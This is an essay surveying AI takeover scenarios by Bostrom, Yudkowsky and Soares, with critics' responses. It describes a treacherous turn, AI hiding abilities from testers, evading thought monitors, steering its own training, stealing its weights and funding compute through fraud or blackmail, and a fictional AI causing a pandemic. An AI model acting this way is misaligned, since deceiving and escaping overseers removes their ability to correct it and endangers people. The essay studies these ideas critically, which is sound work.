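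Bostrom has said little about how the plan itself might fail. In the Oxford Martin School interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, he points out that human writers devise film villains' plans to make a satisfying plot, whereas a real superintelligence's plans "would very likely work". This is reasonable if the machine is as capable as he supposes, but it means the final phase succeeds because of how the machine is defined, rather than because of any step in the story. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, questioned whether much greater intelligence would bring correspondingly greater power. Bostrom had compared a superintelligence's relation to us with a man's relation to a mouse, and Davis asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" Elephants have far larger brains than mice but have never gained control over them.

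### Decisive strategic advantage

The step from the third phase to the fourth requires what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Bostrom suggests that a project that reached strong superintelligence a few months before its rivals might have one. It could then stop the others from catching up and form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A world government would also count as a singleton, and a singleton need not be bad. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) suggests that it might be worth letting some actor gain a decisive advantage, so that it could stabilise the world if countries failed to cooperate over a technology that could destroy everyone.

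Small groups have occasionally overpowered much larger ones. In the discussion below Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader gave the example of the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, each begun by a few hundred men. Others replied that the Spaniards had help from epidemics and many local allies. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo thought this made the comparison better, because an AI might also win by advising one side in a human war. Readers also considered the years when only the United States had atomic bombs. It did not use them to take over the world, and one reader doubted that it could have, since the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory and industry to Germany.

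Arithmetic is a stronger objection to Bostrom's scenario than history is. Suppose a project with a budget of a billion dollars becomes 10,000 times as productive. Its output would then match that of a ten-trillion-dollar economy, which Paul Christiano noted in the same discussion is still only a modest fraction of the world's total. A thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. Another reader objected that an AI could steal what it needed, or concentrate on the few things that matter most, such as armies. Christiano thought it more likely that governments would seize a rich AI project's assets by force. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive advantage, particularly if they took most of the world by surprise. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

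Another argument in the book suggests that unity matters more than raw intelligence. Bostrom asks how capable a patient, careful singleton with no opponents would have to be to eventually spread through much of the reachable universe. He concludes that the threshold is low and that humans already exceed it, but they lack the unity and freedom from opposition that the AI gains by taking over.

### The treacherous turn

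The AI can prepare covertly only if it seems safe to the people testing it. Bostrom tells this part as a story within the larger scenario, in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from chapter 8. Driverless trucks and military drones cause occasional accidents. Engineers respond by making them smarter, and the accidents become rarer. The public concludes from real data that smarter AI is safer, while people who predicted disaster are repeatedly wrong. Large industries and many scientific careers come to depend on further progress. A team then tests a promising seed AI in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. It behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, so the team lets it out.

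In the treacherous turn, the AI cooperates while it is weak. Once it is strong enough, it "strikes", without warning or provocation, and starts to arrange the world to suit its own goals. Those goals don't have to change for this to happen. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, explains that a weak agent gets more by trading with people than by fighting them, and has reason to look friendly to anyone who could shut it down. Past some level of capability, it can take what it wants and resist being shut down.

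Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly. An AI might not care about its own survival. If it expected its makers to replace it with a system with similar goals, it might deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examined it would trust their next design too much. He thinks it would be "hubristic" to assume that people could foresee all such strategies.

If this argument is right, good behaviour is only weak evidence that an AI is safe. Suppose a team thinks there is an 80% chance that its AI is safe, a 10% chance that it is dangerous and will fail a test, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous but will pass every test. After the first perfect set of results, the team can rule out the second case and raise its estimate of safety to 89%. A thousand more perfect results would leave it at 89%. To become more confident, the team needs evidence that the AI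 cannot fake, perhaps from inspecting how it works inside. Someone who thinks deception very unlikely from the start can still learn a lot from tests, so the value of testing depends heavily on the probability of deception, which Bostrom does not estimate.

### When the goal itself goes wrong

An AI can make a treacherous turn without having deceived anyone at first. In Bostrom's main example, programmers give an AI the goal "make the project's sponsor happy". While it is weak, it can do this only in more or less the intended way, by answering questions helpfully, having a delightful personality and making the sponsor money. It gets better at this as it becomes more capable. Eventually it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happier, and more reliably so. If it already has a decisive strategic advantage,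 it goes ahead and nobody can stop it. Otherwise, it may hide the idea until it has one.

Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, which means achieving a goal as specified in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. In a related failure, which he calls infrastructure profusion, an AI turns vast amounts of matter into equipment that serves its goal. The paperclip factories are the standard example, since an AI whose goal is to make more paperclips can always use more resources. The sponsor's AI could do the same, although Bostrom does not take the example this far. Electrodes can fail and power supplies can run out, so an AI trying to make the sponsor's happiness as certain as possible would always have a reason to build another backup.

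Both are what Bostrom calls malignant failures. As the philosopher John Danaher explains in an essay for the IEET, a technology think tank, even a minor mistake in the goals of a superintelligence with a decisive advantage could cause a catastrophe. Less powerful systems also pursue badly specified goals, but their makers can notice the problem and correct it.

### What the scenario needs from the machine

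The four phases depend to very different degrees on the five features of form: agency, unity, breadth, speed of arrival and access to the physical world.

| Phase | Agency | Unity | Breadth | Fast arrival | Physical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-criticality | No | No | AI research | No | No |
| Recursive self-improvement | No | Yes, for one system to pull ahead | AI research at first | Yes | Little |
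| Covert preparation | Yes | Yes, or loyal accomplices | Strategy, plus persuasion or hacking | Helpful | Little |
| Overt implementation | Yes | Yes | Nearly all the superpowers | Helpful | Yes, directly or through people |

Pre-criticality requires little beyond AI that is good at AI research. Without that, people would go on doing the research themselves and there would be no crossover. The AI could be a collection of tools, none of them an agent, that takes over more and more of the research. Several companies could go through this phase at once while people ran the computers.

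Recursive self-improvement could also happen without agency, with human researchers choosing among improvements their tools propose. It could begin with a system that is good at AI research and not much else. Without a single unified system, the intelligence explosion can still happen across a whole industry, but nobody gains a decisive lead. If the process is slow, superintelligence still arrives, but rivals and governments have years to react. Physical access would matter more if the system needed better hardware as well as better software, because somebody would have to build the chips.

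Removing agency would weaken covert preparation the most, because a system with no aims of its own has nothing to hide. The first half of the sponsor example could still happen, since a program that searches for the best way to raise some measure of happiness might propose something terrible, but it would do so openly and someone could refuse. Without unity, the AI would also have to hide from other AI systems or persuade them to join it. In a slow transition, it would have to keep up the deception for years, probably through several software replacements. An AI that was brilliant at research but could not persuade people or break into computers would be stuck in its sandbox unless it developed those skills.

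Overt implementation requires nearly all the properties that the scenario assumes. Without agency, there could still be a takeover, but the people who controlled the superintelligent tools would carry it out. Without unity, the result might be a coalition of AI systems or a war between them. A system would need people to work for it if it lacked physical access, or if it was not broad enough to develop the necessary technology or manage what it had seized. It might still make the important decisions, which would amount to disempowerment, but extinction would be much harder to bring about because the AI would be killing its own workforce. If the whole transition were slow, the AI might still take control eventually, but people would have had time to prepare.

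People can lose some control over a system even when it is nothing like an agent. When asked in the Oxford Martin School interview whether people could simply unplug a dangerous AI, Bostrom replied that systems with no will of their own can also be hard to turn off, and asked where the internet's off-switch is.

### Bostrom's hedges and the early reviews

Bostrom never presented this story as a forecast. He called his 2003 paper "cartoonish", and in the preface to the book he says he expects to have made many mistakes. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff deserves to be taken seriously but says that a slow one "cannot be excluded". He also devotes a chapter of the book to worlds with many powerful AIs and no singleton. In the 2020 paper, Bostrom and colleagues assume that superintelligence will arrive this century and do not argue that this is plausible, though they note that many AI researchers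 take it seriously. They invite sceptics to read the paper as an intellectual exercise.

Brundage was broadly persuaded. In his review, he credited Bostrom with demolishing what Bostrom calls the "null hypothesis", the view that nobody needs to take the future risks of AI seriously yet. But he also wrote that the book "hardly settles the issue" of whether one project could race ahead and take over, and he found it short on concrete proposals for governments and companies. His praise and his doubts are consistent, because Bostrom only had to show that each phase was possible to establish that the danger deserved research. Showing that it was likely would have required estimating how often each phase would succeed, and nobody had the evidence to do that in 2014.

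### Bostrom in 2025 and 2026

Bostrom told a London newspaper in 2025, "It's all happening now." Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, reports that Bostrom thought the world was on track towards AGI and that some of his ideas about it were changing. Bostrom's recent papers still include the danger of misaligned AI, but in a quite different context from the 2014 story.

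Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI, with shareholders worldwide and a government that can block unsafe products. He does not say whether one company would be better than several. He notes that competition would give each company less power to shape the effects of AGI, and that if one held back a harmful product, a rival might sell it. He still considers an intelligence explosion possible, and lists both misaligned AI and extreme concentrations of power among the risks. The seed AI in his 2014 scenario belonged to "some group of researchers", whereas the 2025 proposal gives AGI to large companies that already have regulators and competitors, so a system trying to take over would have more people and institutions to get past.

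The bigger surprise came with Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The condition is ordinary mortality. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises average life expectancy when:

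(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. That number is a limit on acceptable risk and does not estimate the actual risk. It depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended people's remaining lives only to 60 years, the limit would fall to about 33%. The calculation also counts only people alive now, whereas Bostrom's 2012 argument about existential risk rested on the enormous number who might live later. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says the paper leaves out other important factors.

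The mathematician Olle Häggström was dismayed by Bostrom's paper. In *full speed ahead*, he describes it as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom had recommended something similar in 2003, when he wrote that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" seemed to be the way to minimise overall risk. His main practical suggestion in 2026 is to move quickly to AGI and then pause before deploying it widely, often for months or a few years. He expects safety research to advance fastest during this pause, because researchers could study the actual system instead of its weaker predecessors.

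The pause could do a lot to interrupt the 2014 scenario if there is time for it. Bostrom once thought AI might go from human level to superintelligence in days. He now notes that AI could spread through the economy in many small steps, with no single moment of launch, but he models the launch as a single event for simplicity. In one version of the model, the team runs repeated safety tests, and a system with a 95% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 95% of the time, but an AI in the covert preparation phase would pass every test.

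## What happens, step by step, in Yudkowsky's scenarios?

Six years before Bostrom's book, Yudkowsky published a takeover story with far fewer steps. An AI becomes much smarter than people, gains a technology that can rearrange matter on a large scale, and uses it to pursue its goals. In 2025, he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a longer story that unfolds over several years. Unlike in the first story, the AI gains control before it becomes superintelligent.

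### Minds unlike ours

Yudkowsky (2006) drafted the first story for a collection that Bostrom co-edited, where it appeared as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). Much of the chapter is about how people misjudge AI. One common mistake is to imagine any intelligent system as a kind of person. Yudkowsky cites an experiment in which Barrett and Keil told one group stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the Earth, and told another group the same stories about God. People still tended to think of Uncomp as humanlike, though less so than God.

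Yudkowsky asks readers to picture a map of all possible minds. Humans occupy a tiny dot on it, inside a slightly larger circle for all biological life, and AI designs could fall anywhere else. Two AIs might be less alike than a person and a petunia, so he refuses to say what AIs in general will do. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. He makes the same objection to arguments that AI will wipe out humanity because it could, or that it will cure diseases because it could.

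An observer can sometimes predict where a system will end up. When a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through an unfamiliar city, Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he knows they will reach the airport. He uses the term "optimisation process" for a system that reliably steers events towards some target. His prediction works only because he knows the target, and knowing an AI's target is the hard part.

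### A week to nanotechnology

The chapter's illustration begins with an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person but has no robots or laboratories. It learns enough about how proteins fold to design new ones. It then orders the materials from commercial suppliers and finds a person willing to combine them, which produces a crude molecular machine that can follow instructions. The AI uses that machine to build a better one, and keeps improving them until it has molecular nanotechnology, meaning tiny machines that assemble things atom by atom and can copy themselves.

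Yudkowsky guesses that this would take about a week. At a millionfold speed-up, the AI would have the equivalent of about 19,000 years to think in that week. It would not need armies or blackmail. It would not need to hate people either, because, as Yudkowsky writes, "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else."

Yudkowsky presented the scenario as speculation, calling it "strictly something I am thinking of", and supposed that a cleverer mind would find a better route. His main claim was that a fast mind would look for "rapid infrastructure", a way to act on the physical world at its own speed, and would try another way if one was blocked. He also thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, so everything might depend on the first AI to cross some threshold. But he wanted safety plans that would still work if no jump came.

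The first step has since happened without the others. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods can measure them. Scientists now regard the prediction problem for single proteins as largely solved. AlphaFold is a specialised system that cannot write emails or hire an assistant. Biologists have used it for years, and nobody has built self-copying molecular machinery with it.

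The scenario was about what a very fast general mind would do with the ability to predict protein folding, so AlphaFold does not refute it. The people who use AlphaFold think at ordinary speed and are not trying to take over the world. But Yudkowsky counted his one week from when "the fast intelligence" solved protein folding, so he was picturing the solution and the dangerous mind arriving together. Instead, people got the tool first and have had years to use it for their own purposes.

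Predicting a protein's shape also turned out to be a long way from building a working machine out of proteins, and faster thinking doesn't make a chemical reaction finish sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would get more out of existing data and simulations, build in wide margins for error, and use its first experiments to make faster laboratories, as Kraus (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Kraus accepts that these techniques could speed up research a great deal but doubts that they would make self-copying factories easy to invent. AlphaFold's history doesn't settle whether they would, but it doesn't support the figure of one week.

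### AGI Ruin

By 2022 Yudkowsky had become much more pessimistic. On 1 April that year he announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Two months later he set out his reasons in *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), which he called a "poorly organized list of individual rants". He argued that training alone cannot make a powerful AGI safe, because the system will meet situations unlike any in its training. He also argued that people cannot see inside such a system well enough to check it, and that the AI safety field was making no meaningful progress on these problems.

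Yudkowsky set a low standard for success. *Summary of “AGI Ruin”* explains that an AI counts as aligned in his essay if it avoids causing an existential catastrophe.

A follow-up post, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, begins with the power of general intelligence, which it describes as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics even though evolution never selected for that ability. The post predicts that an AGI capable of science and engineering would vastly outperform people immediately or very soon. This is a narrower idea of AGI than most definitions, since a system could do most office work without being able to do original science. The argument would not apply to a system that counted as AGI only because it could do office work.

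### Sable

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, devotes three chapters to a story about an AI called Sable. In SuperSummary's study guide to the book, the story begins in the near future, when a company called Galvanic finishes training Sable. Unlike earlier models, Sable has a long-term memory, gets smarter when it runs on more machines at once, and reasons in long lists of numbers instead of words. Galvanic tests it by running it overnight for 16 hours on 200,000 specialised chips to solve a set of hard mathematical problems. Sable thinks as many lists of numbers that night as a person could think words in 14,000 years, according to passages quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

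Sable was trained on games, difficult problems and exercises in deception, and by succeeding at them it picked up habits such as seeking knowledge, probing the limits of every problem and never wasting a scarce resource. *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, calls these habits the seeds of strange preferences that nobody intended. Galvanic has trained Sable not to escape and monitors its thoughts for signs of trouble. But an hour into the run, Sable has developed a new way of thinking that the monitors can't recognise, and it concludes that it could achieve more if it were free.

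Sable has no direct internet access, so it uses its own training. It knows that Galvanic will adjust it the next day to reinforce whatever thinking solved the problems. So while working on the mathematics, it repeats thoughts it wants future copies to have. It solves a few modest problems but leaves the most famous one, the Riemann hypothesis, unproved to avoid attention. The engineers are pleased. Their training reinforces the hidden plan along with the mathematics, and they release Sable to corporate customers a few days later.

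The copies on customers' networks begin to work together. They steal the file containing the model and pay for 2,000 chips with money from theft, fraud or blackmail, so that one copy can run unmonitored. Sable then tries to make itself smarter but faces the same problem as Galvanic. More training might change its goals, and it doesn't understand itself well enough to redesign itself by hand. Instead it breaks into Galvanic and replaces the company's next consumer model with a version of its own. Over the following months, copies take remote jobs, befriend lonely people, run scams and sabotage rival AI companies.

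Sable still can't kill everyone, because it needs people to keep the power on. It causes a pandemic that gives its victims several cancers at once. Governments hand over every available chip so that Sable's consumer version can work out individual cures, and robots replace the workers who have died. Three years after its training, Sable understands its own mind and improves itself into a superintelligence. It develops nanotechnology in about a week, as long as Yudkowsky allowed in the 2008 chapter. It then covers the Earth with power plants whose waste heat boils the oceans. Anyone still alive dies, either because the AI kills them deliberately or as a side effect.

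The authors say that the details are illustrations and that only the ending is a prediction.

### The Riemann hypothesis in the story and in 2026

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrated Sable's capability by saying it could have proved the hypothesis overnight. A proof came with the help of AI in November 2026, fourteen months after the book appeared.

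So Yudkowsky and Soares were right that AI could soon reach this level in mathematics. The rest of their scenario requires abilities and motives that proving a theorem does not. For example, Sable has a lasting memory, whereas GPT-6 Astra, released two months before the proof, still lost what it had learned when a session ended. The real AI also helped produce the proof instead of holding it back. Other systems could be hiding what they can do, but this case shows that an AI can be this skilled without being secretive like Sable.

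### Goals that nobody wrote

In 2006, Yudkowsky thought AI safety meant choosing an AI's goals and building them in correctly. He thought the program might not work as its makers believed, which he called technical failure, or they might build the wrong thing, which would help nobody even if it worked perfectly. He hoped for designs that engineers understood, perhaps including an AI that used mathematical proof to check each change to its own code.

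The book is about systems that Yudkowsky and Soares call "grown, not crafted". Developers never write down the goals of these systems. They adjust billions of numbers until the model performs well, and they can't tell from the numbers what goals it will pursue in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that training a system to succeed trains it to behave as if it wants things. For instance, a chess program that learns to win also learns to protect its queen.

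They compare training with evolution to explain how those wants could differ from what developers intended. As Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) summarises the comparison, evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people use contraception, join monasteries and spend their lives on physics. In the book's example, a chatbot trained to keep users engaged ends up preferring artificial chat partners to real people. In another version, it prefers odd strings of text that trigger its sense of engagement more strongly than any conversation could.

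*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a MIRI researcher's defence of the book, quotes Yudkowsky on how his view changed. He used to worry about near misses, such as an AI that cared about love and happiness but not about music or freedom. He now thinks current methods are too crude to get that close. Developers might get some goals roughly right for the situations in training, but in other situations the AI might satisfy those goals in a way that looks nothing like what the developers hoped for.

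The defence answers Clara Collier's review, *More Was Possible*. Collier finds it suspicious that the technology changed completely while the conclusion stayed the same, and says that Yudkowsky's 2006 argument relied on an AI's values shifting suddenly as it improved itself. His draft doesn't support this. In it, he argues that an AI would have reason to keep its goals, just as he would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder. He also describes researchers who combine working algorithms without understanding the resulting system, and who wrongly believe it will be friendly. Building opaque systems, which is now the usual way to make AI, already worried him in 2006 as one way to make it badly.

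Collier is more persuasive about the models themselves. They learn from human writing, and when they have misbehaved, their motives have seemed familiar rather than alien. Chatbots flatter their users, for example, because flattery keeps people talking. Kraus adds that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, run tests and change course. The MIRI researcher doubts that anyone knows what motivates a chatbot, even one that talks like a jealous lover. That doubt is a fair reason to avoid both reading human feelings into a machine and being sure that its motives are alien.

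### MIRI's current position

MIRI's own statement of its case does not depend on Sable. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), which the institute updated in December 2025, makes five main claims:

- AI capabilities have no ceiling at the human level.
- Superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals.
- Those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.
- Building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.
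- A sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe.

MIRI says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods or understanding, "the expected outcome is human extinction". MIRI does not claim that a safe superintelligence is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to halt the research in the meantime, with inspectors monitoring large collections of AI chips.

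MIRI supports the first claim with cases in which AI passed the best people almost as soon as it caught up with them, such as protein structure prediction and the board game Go. In three days, AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about Go to outplaying every human. But both tasks are narrow, and a computer can easily score the answers. Progress in general systems has been less abrupt. Collier points out that Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, and that it has instead spent plenty of time in between.

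### What reviewers made of Sable

Alexander objected mainly to Sable's ability to become much smarter by running on more machines. He called it a "deus ex machina" because it allowed one AI to go from safe to dangerous overnight. Without it, he would expect many competing AIs to improve over several years. He wrote that if the authors thought such a technique was likely, they should have argued for it.

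The MIRI researcher replied that the technique was a breakthrough like others in the recent history of AI and that the argument didn't depend on it. A 40-minute video of the story by AI in Context tested this, in a way, by leaving the technique out. In the video, Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies and retrains itself. This shows that a similar story can work with more ordinary technology, but the copies have to cooperate with each other, which a single mind spread across 200,000 chips wouldn't need to do.

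If Anyone Builds It's *Why did you tell a story with only one AI* explains why no other AI in the story is as smart as Sable. It calls this a best guess, since ChatGPT was basically alone in its class when it came out. It compares small differences between AIs to small differences between nuclear reactions. If each neutron produces 0.98 more, the reaction dies out, and if each produces 1.02, it explodes. It adds that a story with several AIs would have been harder to write and would probably have ended the same way, because it makes little difference whether one AI or a group disempowers humanity.

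Collier objected that the book never defends the idea of a rapid jump to superintelligence. The MIRI researcher answered that Sable improves itself only after it has taken control, and that the takeover doesn't involve nanotechnology. Collier accepted in the comments that some of her wording had been inaccurate, but she still thought the story needed a sharp break with earlier AI, because one night Sable suddenly seems to have a new desire to escape and a plan that works. Another commenter replied that earlier models could have had the same thoughts but been unable to act on them.

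If that is right, the break is smaller, but people would have had more warning. Researchers could have studied the earlier, clumsier attempts, and Collier asks why those lessons would not help them contain Sable. She also reports that the biologists she consulted were extremely sceptical of the bioengineering in such stories, because it would need many rounds of slow experiments.

Kraus finds the behaviour of everyone else the least believable part. Galvanic does no real safety testing, and hundreds of companies adopt the model just as uncritically. Governments have no meaningful rules for AI, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. Kraus thought this unrealistic in 2025 and even less likely in a world where AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis. By the time AI helped prove it, California had its law on loss-of-control incidents. The story would have to include such precautions,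 though they might not stop Sable.

Alexander made nearly the opposite complaint. He thought the hacking and the plague were unnecessary, because people would willingly hand over the economy to AI if it made them money. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says the scenario was deliberately made slow and comprehensible. In a faster version, Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. It calls that version entirely plausible but says readers would probably find it less believable.

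*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects more broadly that the book offers parables and a story about a fictional AI where readers would expect evidence. The story does show where people might step in. But like Bostrom's, it can't show how likely the outcome is, and the book's title leaves no room for doubt. Another review, also called *Book Review*, largely agrees with the authors but would add "probably" before "dies". Collier, too, would accept the claim that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high. The dispute is therefore more about whether the authors' certainty is justified than about whether superintelligence is dangerous.

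### What the stories assume about the machine

| Feature | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Sable, 2025 | Bostrom, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Pursues a target its makers got wrong | Pursues aims that training left behind | Pursues goals its makers would reject |
| One or many | One AI, the first across a threshold | Many copies with one plan | One system |
| Breadth | Science, engineering and some persuasion | Very broad, with a specialist version for biology | AI research first, then nearly everything |
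| Speed of arrival | A sharp jump, then about a week | A jump overnight, then about three years to superintelligence | An intelligence explosion before the takeover |
| Physical access | Suppliers and one helper, then nanotechnology | Customers, hired or deceived people, and robots | People at first, then new technology |

In all three stories, the AI has to be an agent. The stories differ most over when it becomes superintelligent. In Yudkowsky's 2008 story, the AI is overwhelmingly intelligent from the start, so it needs almost nothing from people. Bostrom's AI also becomes superintelligent before it takes over, during the second of his four phases. Sable takes over before it becomes superintelligent, so it needs people's money, chips and labour for years, and they have many more chances to notice.

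Sable also relies heavily on its copies working together. They run on the networks of hundreds of companies, and in the story they stay united because Galvanic's own training put the same plan into each one. If their goals diverged after their release, they might stop cooperating.

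## Must an argument for catastrophe name the route?

Yudkowsky and Soares stand by the ending of the Sable story but not by the plague, the stolen chips or any other step on the way. They think people can know that a superintelligence would defeat humanity without knowing how it would do so. Their critics see this as a prediction that nobody can check.

### Losing to Kasparov

Yudkowsky's model for this kind of prediction is chess. In *Belief in Intelligence*, his essay in the online collection Read the Sequences, he admits that he can't guess the moves of the former world champion Garry Kasparov. He couldn't guess a lesser grandmaster's moves either, and in any given position he would make the same guess for both players. So what does he mean by calling Kasparov the better player?

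He answers that the belief is about how the game ends. He expects a final position in which Kasparov has won. A draw or a loss would count against that prediction, so it is falsifiable even though it doesn't specify any moves. To make it, he has to know what Kasparov wants and that Kasparov is good enough to get it.

Chess players can even put a number on such a prediction. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is:

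1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* puts the chess program Stockfish's rating at 3700 and the human record at 2882. The 818-point gap gives Stockfish an expected score of about 99%, which one can calculate without naming any move it would play.

But ratings come from games people and programs have already played. No AGI has competed against humanity, so the argument depends on how closely such a conflict would resemble a game. A novice can foresee losing to a master because there is a real contest, the gap in skill is large, the game has fixed bounds and the players want opposite things.

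### From the board to the world

A novice enters a contest by sitting down to play, but people would be in a contest with an AI only if it were an agent with aims they might obstruct. Bengio points out in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that someone might simply give an AI such aims. He has in mind a small minority who would welcome AI overlords. This possibility makes a contest easier to imagine, but a person would have started it.

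In chess, whatever helps one player hurts the other, but people and companies with different aims often trade or leave each other alone. Yudkowsky also knows that Kasparov wants to win, whereas nobody knows what an AGI would want. To predict that humanity loses without knowing the AGI's goals, the argument for catastrophe depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal calls for resources and survival.

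Yudkowsky defends the idea of a large skill gap in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a story from November 2025. A character named Mr. Humman believes that a chess player learns the most important lessons first, so a stronger player might be only 10% better than he is at, say, attacking two pieces at once with a knight. But he declines to bet a lot of money on beating that player.

Mr. Humman is wrong about chess, but he might be right about some other skills. Scott Alexander considers forecasting in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* On some questions about world events, better technique seems to add little compared with knowing basic facts, such as which country the question is about. Alexander sees more room for genius on a question like whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. A takeover would draw on many skills, and the gap between AGI and people could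 be enormous in some and modest in others. The AI wouldn't have to be ahead in all of them, just as Stockfish wins at chess even though it doesn't understand every position better than every human.

The bounds of the game are the hardest part of the chess analogy to apply to AGI. Chess players start with equal pieces, whereas people would control the power stations, the armies and the off switch at the start of a contest with AGI. In the comments on *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, a strong amateur reports beating Stockfish on the first try when it began without a rook. But the same player was "getting crushed" by LeelaQueenOdds, an engine designed to play without its queen, from positions that should have been easy to win. Extra pieces can make up for a large gap in skill, but they help much less against an opponent that has practised playing at a disadvantage.

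*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* draws a similar lesson from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program: "superintelligence is not omnipotence". The writer would nonetheless bet a life's savings on AlphaZero against all the world's grandmasters working together.

The real world also has no list of legal moves. This helps the AI, which might do something nobody has thought of, but it also helps people, who can cut the power or bring in other AI systems. Chess shows that a prediction without a route can be sound when all four conditions hold, but it doesn't show whether they would hold for AGI.

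### The price of detail

Stories describe the route that the chess argument leaves out, but every added detail makes a story less likely to be true as told. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that an AI will escape its developer's control in the next ten years.

| What happens | Chance, given the line above | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| An AI escapes its developer's control | – | 20% |
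| It does so by breaking through network security | 50% | 10% |
| It then moves to rented chips | 60% | 6% |
| It pays for them with stolen money | 50% | 3% |

The full story is much easier to picture than the first line, but less than a sixth as likely. It has to be less likely because an AI escapes in every future where the full story comes true.

Now suppose that banks make the theft impossible. That rules out the full story, but it lowers the chance of an escape by at most three points, from 20% to 17%, and by less if the AI would have found another way to pay. This is why critics can refute Sable's plague, or the mail-order proteins in Yudkowsky's 2008 story, without weakening the general claim much.

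However, if the 20% estimate came from thinking of several routes, it should fall each time critics rule one out. Someone who still says 20% after every known route has been ruled out needs a reason that doesn't depend on routes. The chess argument is supposed to be that reason, so it matters a great deal whether its four conditions hold.

The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* on Astral Codex Ten, suspects that the vagueness favours pessimists. He argues that no one can foresee such distant futures, and that the longer people try, the gloomier they get. Destruction can be described with just "boom!", whereas a good outcome requires an account of how everything fits together. This may well explain some of the gloom. But concluding that the future will be safe because nobody can foresee it is a mistake, which Alexander calls the "Safe Uncertainty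 Fallacy".

### The missing last stage

Some people who take the danger seriously also complain that the route is missing. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a blog essay, divides the standard argument into three stages: someone develops AGI, the AGI ends up competing with people for resources, and the AGI wins. The essay finds plenty of writing about the first two stages but little about the third, where authors often just assert that the AGI wins and point to advanced nanotechnology, rapid self-improvement or an ability to talk anyone into anything.

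Nintil suspects that one cause is Vingean uncertainty, Yudkowsky's term, after Vernor Vinge, for being fairly sure that a very intelligent system will reach its goal while having little idea how. In the strong form, people can't conceive of what the system might do, just as someone in the tenth century who was asked how to cool a room would never have thought of air conditioning. Anyone who accepts this has little reason to study routes, since the AGI will always find another.

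Nintil rejects the strong form because people now roughly know the laws of physics, which tenth-century people did not. This is a good answer to scenarios that need new physics, but it works less well for computer networks, where attackers keep finding unexpected weaknesses in systems that people designed. Nintil partly concedes this, noting that every software engineer has seen code pass its tests and then go wrong.

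The last stage is still underdeveloped in recent academic work. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) rebuild the takeover argument in five steps. The first four each give a cause, such as the difficulty of specifying what people want or an AI's reasons for resisting shutdown. The fifth is that a superintelligence's mental superiority would make it "virtually impossible" for humans to regain control. In support, they list abilities it could have, such as exploiting unknown vulnerabilities and predicting human behaviour, but they don't describe a sequence of events in which people try to regain control and fail.

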